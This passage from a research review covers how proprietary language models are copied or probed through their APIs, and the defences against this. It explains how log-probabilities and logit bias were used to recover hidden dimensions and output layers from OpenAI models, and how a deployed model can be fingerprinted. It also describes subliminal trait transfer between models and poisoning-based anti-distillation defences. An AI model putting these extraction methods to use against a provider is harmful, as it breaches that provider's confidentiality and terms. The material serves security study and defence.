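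They also varied which of BERT's two sizes the service and the copier started from. A copier did better by starting from the larger BERT, even when the service used the smaller one. For a given starting model, the copy was better when the service had used the same one. Copies that started without pretraining were much worse. Having a strong base model therefore helped a copier more than knowing which base the service had used.

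*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a shared base model can affect what a student model learns. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers and trained another copy of the same base model on the lists. This student then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The trait generally did not pass between models with different bases, but it did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same initial weights.

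A simplified version of their mathematical explanation shows why the starting point matters. Let the student have weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that fine-tuning made. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of slopes relating each weight to each output. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

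Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore bring the student closer to the teacher's views on owls. If the two models start from unrelated weights, Δ is no longer small and the argument fails.

A copier that starts from the same base as the teacher may therefore pick up features of the teacher that aren't visible in its answers. Ordinary imitation doesn't depend on this effect. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, for instance, GPT-5.2-chat's marking helped a Qwen model from a different company. Concealing the base protects a company like OpenAI less than it protects one that fine-tuned a public model, because nobody outside OpenAI can start from GPT-4's base, even if they know what it is.

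Some pairs of models distil badly, so a copier who knows the teacher well enough to choose a compatible student might seem to have an advantage. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined five pairs of open-weight models, checking whether the teacher's probabilities favoured the student's correct or incorrect attempt at the same question. On a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher favoured the incorrect attempt 65.6% of the time when the student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. The figure was 37.5% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 student.

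But in all five pairs the teacher and student belonged to the same family, so choosing a student related to the teacher did not prevent the problem. Using a larger teacher from the family did not reliably help either. On open-ended instructions, the small Gemma student's probabilities were closer to those of the 12-billion-parameter teacher than to those of the 27-billion-parameter one, while the Qwen student's were closest to those of the largest teacher. Zhan and colleagues measured how well a teacher's probabilities guide a student, but a copier who receives only text can't use that guidance. Such a copier can instead train several small students and keep the best.

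### Identifying a hidden model

A company may not be able to hide which model its application uses. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) developed *LLMmap*, a tool that identifies the model behind an application from its answers. It sends a few prompts chosen because models respond to them differently, such as questions about the model's origin or requests that it might refuse. A trained classifier then compares the answers with those of known models. With eight interactions, it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, including when the application added its own hidden instructions or sampled its answers at random.

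The tool reads only text, so withholding scores doesn't stop it. If it identifies an open-weight model, the copier can look up the full architecture and download the same base model, so concealment fails in the case where it could have helped most. If it identifies GPT-4, the copier learns the product's name but not its architecture.

Details of a closed model can become public even when its developer withholds them. The newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it presented as GPT-4's architecture, including the parameter count and the number of layers, but OpenAI did not confirm these details. Researchers have also measured the hidden dimension of some OpenAI models through the API.

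### What secrecy protects, and who pays for it

Concealing a model's architecture has uses besides preventing imitation. Zhou and colleagues count architectural details among a provider's assets, along with its weights. A rival with enough money to train its own large model could avoid much experimentation by learning which design worked, how much data it took and how the training was done. Censoring outputs doesn't protect against such a rival, because it doesn't need the teacher's answers. It resembles the competitor Sutskever described much more than it resembles a copier with a few hundred dollars and a downloaded model.

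Some critics suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid lawsuits over copyrighted training data. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that the company withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He didn't answer when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

Hiding a model's layer count does little harm to ordinary customers, and certainly less than a lender suffers when a service stops returning probabilities. It mostly harms people who study or check the model. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic AI told Vincent that users need to know what assumptions a model contains to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. His complaint was mainly about the training data, which a provider could describe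 without revealing the architecture. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to make a business decision but asked how outside researchers were supposed to propose fixes for a model they couldn't examine.

Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study such models, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access to its systems. In the technical report, OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI would still choose the advisers and make the decision. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought the company's reasons for secrecy were good but told Vincent that individual companies shouldn't be the ones to decide. She wanted agreed rules, with independent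 third parties doing more to judge the risks of releasing a model.

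## Hidden dimensions recovered from OpenAI's log-probabilities

OpenAI kept the design of its models secret, but until March 2024 its API returned enough log-probabilities for a customer to work out part of it. Two teams independently published the method that month. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models and recovered the whole final layer of two. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

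### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

In its last step, a language model turns a hidden vector, the list of internal numbers it has computed from the text so far, into one logit for each token:

z = Wh

Here h is the hidden vector, z is the list of logits, and W is the output matrix, which has one row of weights per token. The hidden dimension, d, is the number of entries in h, and it is usually much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

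Suppose a model has five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The table gives its output matrix and its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| E | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

An outsider sees only the logits. For every token, the third prompt's logit is twice the first prompt's minus the second's. A fourth prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists, because any hidden vector with two entries is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3). However many prompts the outsider sends, only two of the lists are independent, which matches the hidden dimension of two.

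Real responses contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of others. Singular value decomposition can still be used, because it finds the perpendicular directions in which the stacked responses extend and measures how far they extend in each. These measurements are called singular values. The three responses above have singular values of 9.84, 6.10 and 0, and rounding errors would make the last one tiny instead of zero. The attacker sends more than d prompts and looks for where the singular values suddenly drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at almost exactly the 2,048th value, and sending more prompts did not move it.

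APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, but this doesn't hide the pattern. Within one response, each log-probability is its logit minus the same constant. Subtracting the average log-probability removes the constant. For the first prompt in the table, that leaves 0.4, −0.6, 1.4, 1.4 and −2.6, which are the logits minus their average of 1.6. Finlayson and colleagues proved that the adjusted lists still fit in a space of d dimensions.

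OpenAI's API returned only the five highest log-probabilities, but OpenAI and Google also offered a logit bias setting that let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. Both research teams could use this setting to rebuild the full list by combining the answers to many queries.

### An output matrix with an unknown transformation

The decomposition that reveals the hidden dimension also gives the attacker a version of the output matrix. It equals WG, where G is an unknown matrix with d rows and d columns. The logits can't reveal G, because for any G with an inverse,

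Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

In the five-token model, suppose someone doubles the first column of W and halves the first entry of every hidden vector. The row for token C changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the first hidden vector from (2, 1) to (1, 1). The logit is 3 in both cases. Different weights in the earlier layers could produce the changed hidden vectors, so an outsider can't tell the two models apart.

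Most language models normalise the hidden vector just before the last step, which puts all the hidden vectors on a sphere. G must preserve this sphere, so it can rotate or reflect the vectors but cannot, for example, double one entry. This reduces the unknown numbers in G from d² to about d²/2. The output matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and Carlini and colleagues showed that fitting this ellipsoid to the logits removes part of the uncertainty. The computation grows with up to the sixth power of d, so they demonstrated it only on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

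*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends this approach one layer deeper. If the layer below passes information through a narrow nonlinear stage, the hidden vectors lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the flat space around it, just as a circle is one-dimensional but lies in a two-dimensional plane. Singular values measure the dimension of the flat space, but the dimension of the curved surface reveals the narrower stage.

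### The five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the attack on six open models whose hidden dimensions were public. For five of them, the estimates were off by at most about one. For the smallest GPT-2, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model uses, which may be fewer than it was designed with.

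OpenAI then gave them permission to attack five of its commercial models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

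Finding the dimension took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI confirmed that all five numbers were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the team also compared the recovered output matrices with the real ones. With the best G, the typical error was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix on the open models. To protect the weights, they did not extract the matrices of the other three models. OpenAI asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 dimensions, and they deleted the data.

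The team also used the responses to determine which kind of normalisation ada and babbage used. LayerNorm, a common method, subtracts the average of a hidden vector's entries before rescaling it, which removes one dimension, while RMSNorm only rescales. Subtracting the average response from every response exposes the missing dimension. The team found a dimension missing in both models, which meant that both used LayerNorm.

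Finlayson and colleagues did not have OpenAI's confirmation, so their figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is less certain. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 full responses from a later version of the model. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the real dimension was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty responses would make the dimension look larger. For example, 504 faulty responses would make 4,096 look like 4,600.

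The range is reasonable evidence for an upper limit. The tradition of using powers of two only weakly supports 4,096, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a dimension of 4,096 are about that size. But the hidden dimension gives only a model's width. If GPT-3.5 Turbo was a mixture of experts, it could have had many more parameters in total.

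### What stayed hidden

The output matrix is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. The attack works because the model's last step is a plain matrix multiplication. The earlier layers are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to even one of them. Those layers compute the hidden vector that the output matrix takes as input, so someone who has only the matrix can't generate text.

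Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and left open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation. Finlayson and colleagues thought that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model. Their view fits earlier experiments with image classifiers, in which copiers did well using architectures different from the original's.

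An imitator could train a student on the full distribution using the rebuilt logits, but rebuilding them took many API calls. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that one full list would take about 25,000 calls for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo. Once an attacker has d independent lists, they can use linear algebra to compute most of each new one, which reduces the number to about 800 calls. Each list covers only one position in a text, so a training set with a million positions would still need about 800 million calls, while a single ordinary call can return hundreds of tokens of text.

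### How Google and OpenAI responded

Carlini and his co-authors give the timeline in a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the idea for the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. OpenAI announced log-probabilities for its chat models at its DevDay event in November and added them later, as developers noted in the forum thread *Accessing logprob from API*. The researchers warned the affected companies in December. After a standard 90-day period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined log-probabilities with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

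OpenAI's customers noticed the change at once. One wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now* that logit bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. They had used a large bias to make the returned list contain only the tokens they wanted to score. Another customer reported in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that the API now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five, but customers could no longer use logit bias to get the log-probabilities of tokens outside that list.

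The limits did not rule out the attack. Carlini and colleagues found that it cost about ten times as much when logit bias and log-probabilities could not be used together, and they had slower versions that needed no log-probabilities. Removing logit bias would have blocked all their methods, but customers use it to ban unwanted words and to control the form of an answer. The researchers suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would keep some of those uses.

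They also proposed a way to mislead attackers about the hidden dimension. The owner adds extra columns to the output matrix and feeds them random noise, with weights too small to affect the text noticeably. In a test, this made the smallest GPT-2 appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768. The method conceals the architecture even when the API returns every logit.

Twenty log-probabilities from a single API call can still reveal the number format in which a model stores its logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. If a format could store only multiples of 0.25, a model with three logits of 4.25, 2.5 and 0.75 would return log-probabilities of −0.1856, −1.9356 and −3.6856. Adding 4.4356 to each gives multiples of 0.25 again, and with 20 numbers such a match would be unlikely to happen by chance. Real formats have uneven gaps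 between the values they can store, but the same search for a number to add works. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

### Log-probabilities in current APIs

OpenAI has since withdrawn log-probabilities from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to stop requesting log-probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which isn't possible with some models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't return them. Where log-probabilities are available, OpenAI returns at most 20 per token.

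| OpenAI model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, until the models shut down on 14 January 2027 |

The shutdown dates come from OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, which still lists log-probabilities and logit bias as settings customers can send. After January, customers who need log-probabilities from OpenAI will have to use models with reasoning switched off. The guide to GPT-6 doesn't give a reason for this restriction, which also applies to temperature and another sampling setting, so preventing imitation may not be the main purpose. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models.

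Whether customers could get log-probabilities from Google has depended on which interface they used. In the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a developer posting as Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that mimics OpenAI's. Someone replied that this interface didn't support them yet. Zhang and colleagues did obtain log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0, so Google must have returned them another way.

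### What customers lose

Log-probabilities let customers measure a model's certainty cheaply. Suppose a company uses a model to sort support requests and wants staff to check any request where the model's chosen category has a probability below 0.9. With log-probabilities, the company pays for one call per request. Without them, it can estimate the probability by paying for many calls and counting the answers, but the estimate is less precise. If the true probability is 0.9, an estimate from 20 calls is typically off by about seven percentage points, and one from 100 calls by about three.

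A probability is useful for such decisions only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Customers can check this on their own data by comparing the model's probabilities with how often its answers are right. If the provider returns only text, they must first estimate each probability by repeated sampling.

Some evaluations also need scores. One common measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text:

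perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A customer needs log-probabilities for the tokens in the prompt to calculate the perplexity of an existing text, but OpenAI stopped providing them in 2023. An evaluator running a multiple-choice test may want to compare the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D. A list of the top 20 tokens may omit one of these answers, and customers can no longer use logit bias to bring it into the list.

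Full logits would also let customers check the provider. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the space containing a model's logits acts as a signature, which they used to match full logits to the exact Pythia training checkpoint that produced them. If a provider's logits change but stay in the same space, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling an open-weight model in breach of its licence, although slight further training would disguise the model. For these reasons, Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of access outweighed the harm to providers and saw no need for the APIs to change.

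### Disturbing the structure of the logits

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes hiding the model's dimension by changing the returned logits so that they no longer fit in a low-dimensional space. The changes are similar to those used in watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical signal in a model's text by raising the logits of tokens chosen with a secret rule.

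Most simple changes to the responses fail to conceal the hidden dimension. Adding the same numbers to every response increases the dimension by at most one. The secret matrix that Fang and colleagues used against distillation would not work either, because multiplying every response by one fixed matrix can't add dimensions. Adding fresh random noise to each response fails, as with Caliber, once the attacker averages enough responses to the same prompt, here about 40. Boyle and colleagues therefore calculate the noise from the model's hidden vector and a secret key, so repeated prompts get the same noise and different prompts get unrelated noise.

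Noise can also make the text worse by changing which token ranks first. To avoid this, the researchers sorted random noise into the same order as the logits before adding it. This failed because, unexpectedly, the order of the tokens was enough to reveal the hidden dimension of their test model, Mistral-7B, when they applied singular value decomposition to the sorted noise without the logits.

Their preferred method first stretches the logits and then adds noise:

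z′ = ln(1 + exp(αz)) + noise

The method draws α at random between 1 and 4 for each prompt. For large positive logits, the first term is close to αz, so the logits of the leading tokens move further apart and noise is less likely to reorder them. The table compares this method with adding noise directly. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects. Perplexity is a larger model's score for text that Mistral-7B wrote, and lower is better. The last column gives the share of probability that moved between tokens.

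| Version of Mistral-7B | MMLU, % | Perplexity | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 3.40 | 0% |
| Fixed increase of 2 on half the tokens | 49.3 | 4.49 | 34% |
| Random noise on a quarter of the tokens | 55.3 | 3.58 | 14% |
| Stretching, then random noise on a quarter | 56.6 | 3.37 | 50% |

None of the attacks the researchers tried recovered the dimension from any of the three altered versions. Stretching before adding noise lowered the exam score by only 1.2 points and barely changed the perplexity. But the text was sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which nearly always picks the top token, so this test provides little evidence about text sampled at ordinary temperatures.

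The method also makes the returned probabilities misleading. The three-token model from the first section has logits of 4, 2 and 0 and gives its top token a probability of 0.867. Even before any noise is added, stretching would change that to 0.843 if α were 1 and to more than 0.999 if α were 4. If a customer sends staff every answer with a probability below 0.9, then α, which the customer can't see, would affect which answers staff receive. The defence would let a provider keep returning log-probabilities, but it would make them unreliable for customers who need calibrated scores.

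Boyle and colleagues' defence would not hinder an imitator who trains on text, because the model's answers remain nearly as good as before. They acknowledge that major providers have already removed the queries that the 2024 attack relied on. They tested their defence on Mistral-7B and GPT-2, not on a commercial service. This is common. In a review of 120 studies, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks there.

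## Text altered or shortened to make it teach badly

A provider that returns only text can still try to make that text less useful for training. Since 2025, researchers have changed how a model picks its tokens, retrained its last layer, and paraphrased, corrupted or shortened its answers. Most of this work concerns reasoning traces, because a student usually learns much more from worked solutions than from bare answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces, but a customer who asks for a proof still needs to see the steps. Customers also read the text, so they are more likely to notice an altered explanation than an altered score.

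### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, looked for tokens that the teacher considers likely but that would make a student worse if it trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it uses a smaller model of its own as a stand-in. Let θ be the stand-in's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of reasoning traces, where a higher loss means a worse model. One training step on a candidate token x changes the weights to

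θ⁺ = θ + η ∇log p(x; θ)

Here p(x; θ) is the probability that the stand-in gives to x after the text so far, η is the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. The harm done by training on x is the resulting rise in the loss:

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

The sampler adds this harm to the teacher's usual score for the token:

P(x) ∝ exp(log t(x) / T + λ Δ(x))

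where t(x) is the teacher's normal probability for x, T is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Computing Δ directly is far too slow, because it takes a new gradient and a new measurement of the loss for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. But for a small step, Δ(x) is close to η g · ∇log p(x; θ), where g is the gradient of ℓ. The same dot product also gives the rate at which log p(x) changes when the weights move along g. The provider can therefore estimate it by moving the weights a small distance ε in each direction:

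Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ − εg)] / 2ε

λ absorbs the constant η. The provider computes g once and saves two copies of the stand-in, one slightly worse at the task and one slightly better. Running each copy once at each position gives the adjustment for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score goes up if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the better copy.

The table applies this to the three-token teacher from the first section, with ε = 0.01, λ = 0.5 and made-up probabilities for the stand-in.

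| Token | Worse copy | Better copy | Δ̂ | Teacher before | Teacher after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.594 | 0.606 | −1 | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Second | 0.202 | 0.198 | +1 | 0.117 | 0.254 |
| Third | 0.204 | 0.196 | +2 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

The first token remains the most likely, but the teacher now picks one of the others 31% of the time instead of 13%.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. The stand-in was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the student was a Llama 3.2 model of the same size, so the defence had to work on a student from a different model family. On GSM8K, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, the undefended teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. A setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4% lowered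 the student's to 40%. When the researchers instead raised the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell by the same amount, the student still scored about 52%.

A copier is better off without the teacher only if distillation leaves the student with a lower score than it had before. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score this far while the teacher still had 70% accuracy, down about 20 points. Raising the temperature did so only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

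Savani and colleagues estimated that running the stand-in twice for every token roughly doubled the computation. *The Distillation Game* measured a larger overhead, with generation taking 2.9 times as long on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on the harder MATH problems.

The altered text also looks odd. In one of Savani and colleagues' samples, where the teacher was 82% accurate, a sound solution about a girl saving for a wallet ends with the stray words "beverage Stingy Betty". At 71% accuracy, another sample opens with the word "fiber" repeated and a claim that the model exists to provide XML-RPC requests, followed by a correct solution. At 28%, most of the sample is unreadable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method can also make a model switch languages mid-reasoning. A student's accuracy doesn't measure how much harder these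 changes make the reasoning for a customer to follow.

### DOGe

Antidistillation sampling works only while the owner controls how the model picks its tokens. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, built the defence into the model's weights. They retrained only the last layer, the output matrix. In effect, training minimises

L = CE(y, n) − λ · m · KL(n ‖ s)

where y is the correct next token, n is the retrained teacher's probabilities and s is a stand-in student's. The mask m is 1 for tokens in the reasoning and 0 for tokens in the final answer. The first term keeps the teacher accurate, and the second pushes its reasoning away from what the stand-in would predict. The Nasty Teacher's objective has the same form, but it pushes the scores away from those of a normal teacher and has no mask to protect the answers.

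Li and colleagues trained the layer for 100 steps on the teacher's own GSM8K solutions. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for the same DeepSeek-trained teacher that Savani and colleagues used. ARC and CommonsenseQA test science and everyday reasoning, which the defensive training did not cover.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
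| Llama 3.2 student, 1 billion | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma 3 student, 1 billion | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

These effects are large and the teacher loses almost no accuracy, but it is unclear what the students' figures are measured against. Li and colleagues describe the baseline once as a student distilled from the undefended teacher and once as a student with no distillation. If the baseline is the distilled student, the table shows how much the defence worsened the copier's result. If it is a student with no distillation, training on the defended text made the students worse than they were before, and a copier who tested them would discard them and keep the original model.

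The strength of the defence is also hard to set. A third of the default λ gave only modest protection, while about three times the default brought both the teacher's and the student's scores close to zero. Li and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify 30 samples per data set of the teacher's reasoning at the default λ, and between 19% and 31% were labelled unnatural. In a typical successful case, the reasoning was coherent but full of expressions of doubt and repeated checks.

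Li and colleagues say the method also suits models with released weights, because the protection stays in the weights however someone samples from them. That holds if someone downloads the model, generates text and trains a student on it. The protection is much weaker against someone willing to change the model. All the layers below the last one are intact, so an attacker could train a new last layer on ordinary text, or train a student on the hidden states. Li and colleagues note that a provider can easily swap the defensive layer for a standard one. Their experiments covered only students trained on the teacher's text.

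### Nine simpler defences

A provider might prefer a defence that needs no stand-in student or retraining. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared nine defences that only process a finished response. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its separate thinking mode switched off, so its working appeared in the visible text of its solutions. It answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended). Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers and trained a new copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each altered set.

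Three of the defences used another model to paraphrase the answers, either lightly, substantially or completely. Three poisoned the data by replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible but deliberately wrong solutions written by the teacher. One removed the reasoning, and two truncated every answer at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Jiang measured protection by what the student keeps and cost by what the teacher loses:

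Distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

Distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

A provider wants both the effectiveness and the cost to be low. With the reasoning removed, the student solved 31.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, compared with 67.8% with no defence, so the effectiveness was 31.4 / 67.8 = 0.463. The teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, so the cost was 1 − 12.6 / 78.4 = 0.839.

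The table gives students' scores on MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 programming problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversational questions, with answers rated out of ten by a model). The last two columns give effectiveness and cost averaged over the three tests. The first row is the student before distillation. Its effectiveness was calculated for this report from Jiang's scores.

| Training data | Mathematics, % | Code, % | Conversation | Effectiveness | Cost |
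|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 94.5 | 8.04 | 1.007 | – |
| Undefended answers | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Substantial paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Complete paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.962 | 0.052 |
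| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Paraphrasing, poisoning and truncation made little difference to the students. According to Jiang, paraphrasing had little effect because a correct answer in different words still teaches the same thing. Poisoning gradually lowered the conversation score but not the other two. The differences in code scores are too small to show a pattern, since the defended students' highest and lowest scores are only eight problems apart and Jiang trained one student per defence.

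However, distillation without a defence did not help this student much either. The student lost 0.6 points in mathematics and 3 in code, and gained slightly in conversation. A defence can only take away what the teacher's text would have added, and here the text added almost nothing. By Jiang's measure, a copier who kept the original student would have an effectiveness of 1.007, the same as if the defence had failed completely. We therefore can't tell from most of the results near 1 whether the defence was useless or perfect. They do show that the altered text did not damage the student.

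A further problem with the code results is that the student may have seen very little wrong code. To poison the code answers, Jiang told the teacher to write solutions that looked right but were wrong. Replacing 30% of the answers this way should have lowered the teacher's score on the programming test by about 30%, but it fell by only about 1%, so most of the deliberately wrong programs evidently still passed. Removing the reasoning from a programming answer left the body of the function, which is itself a worked solution. That may be why the code score did not fall.

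Every defence would have given honest customers worse answers. Paraphrasing reduced the teacher's code score by between 9% and 12%, because the paraphrasing model sometimes broke programs while rewriting them. Cutting answers at 512 tokens reduced the mathematics score by 13%. Poisoning 30% of answers reduced it by 23.5%, and a customer who got a wrong answer would also have got a convincing argument for it. Companies may still use milder forms of poisoning. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a feature that adds made-up tool definitions to some sessions.

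### Why deleting reasoning cost the teacher its answers

Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, but the teacher's score also fell from 78.4% to 12.6% (from 392 correct answers to 63), which casts doubt on the result. Jiang attributes the drop to the loss of the reasoning. That could explain it if the teacher had to answer without working through the problems, but it had already written its full solutions when the defence deleted the working. The score should have stayed near 78.4% if the final answers had survived, so the defence probably deleted many of them too.

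The likely cause is how the defence finds the answer. Jiang's procedure searches a mathematical solution for markers such as "the answer is", an equals sign or a boxed expression, and keeps the number or formula there. Worked solutions often contain several equals signs. If one reads "the perimeter is 2 × (5 + 7) = 24 metres, so the fence costs 24 × 3 = 72 dollars", a search that stops at the first equals sign returns 24 instead of 72. The grading program could also have failed to recognise correct answers after the surrounding text was removed. Jiang doesn't report how often either happened.

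If the search often picked the wrong number, the training data was full of wrong answers. At the rate seen on the test, only about 380 of the 3,000 mathematics examples would have had a correct one. If the grading program instead marked correct answers as wrong, the training answers may have been right, but the student could have learned to write answers in a form that the program didn't accept. In both cases, the missing reasoning can't fully explain the student's fall from 67.8% to 31.4%. The poisoning results don't rule out harm from wrong answers, because a student that tolerates 30% wrong solutions might not tolerate nearly 90% wrong answers.

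Better evidence comes from a defence that shortened reasoning but kept the answers correct. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes having a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning after the teacher finishes. The provider either instructs the second model or uses gradients to optimise the rewriting directly to harm a student. With optimised rewriting, the teacher's GSM8K accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama student reached 8.6% instead of 57.7%.

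The defence had mostly deleted the reasoning, so customers who needed the explanation would have lost it. *The Distillation Game* examined the published training set of 5,231 examples and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. Nearly 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. The student's 8.6% is in line with the 3.4% that the same Llama model reached in *The Distillation Game*'s answers-only test.

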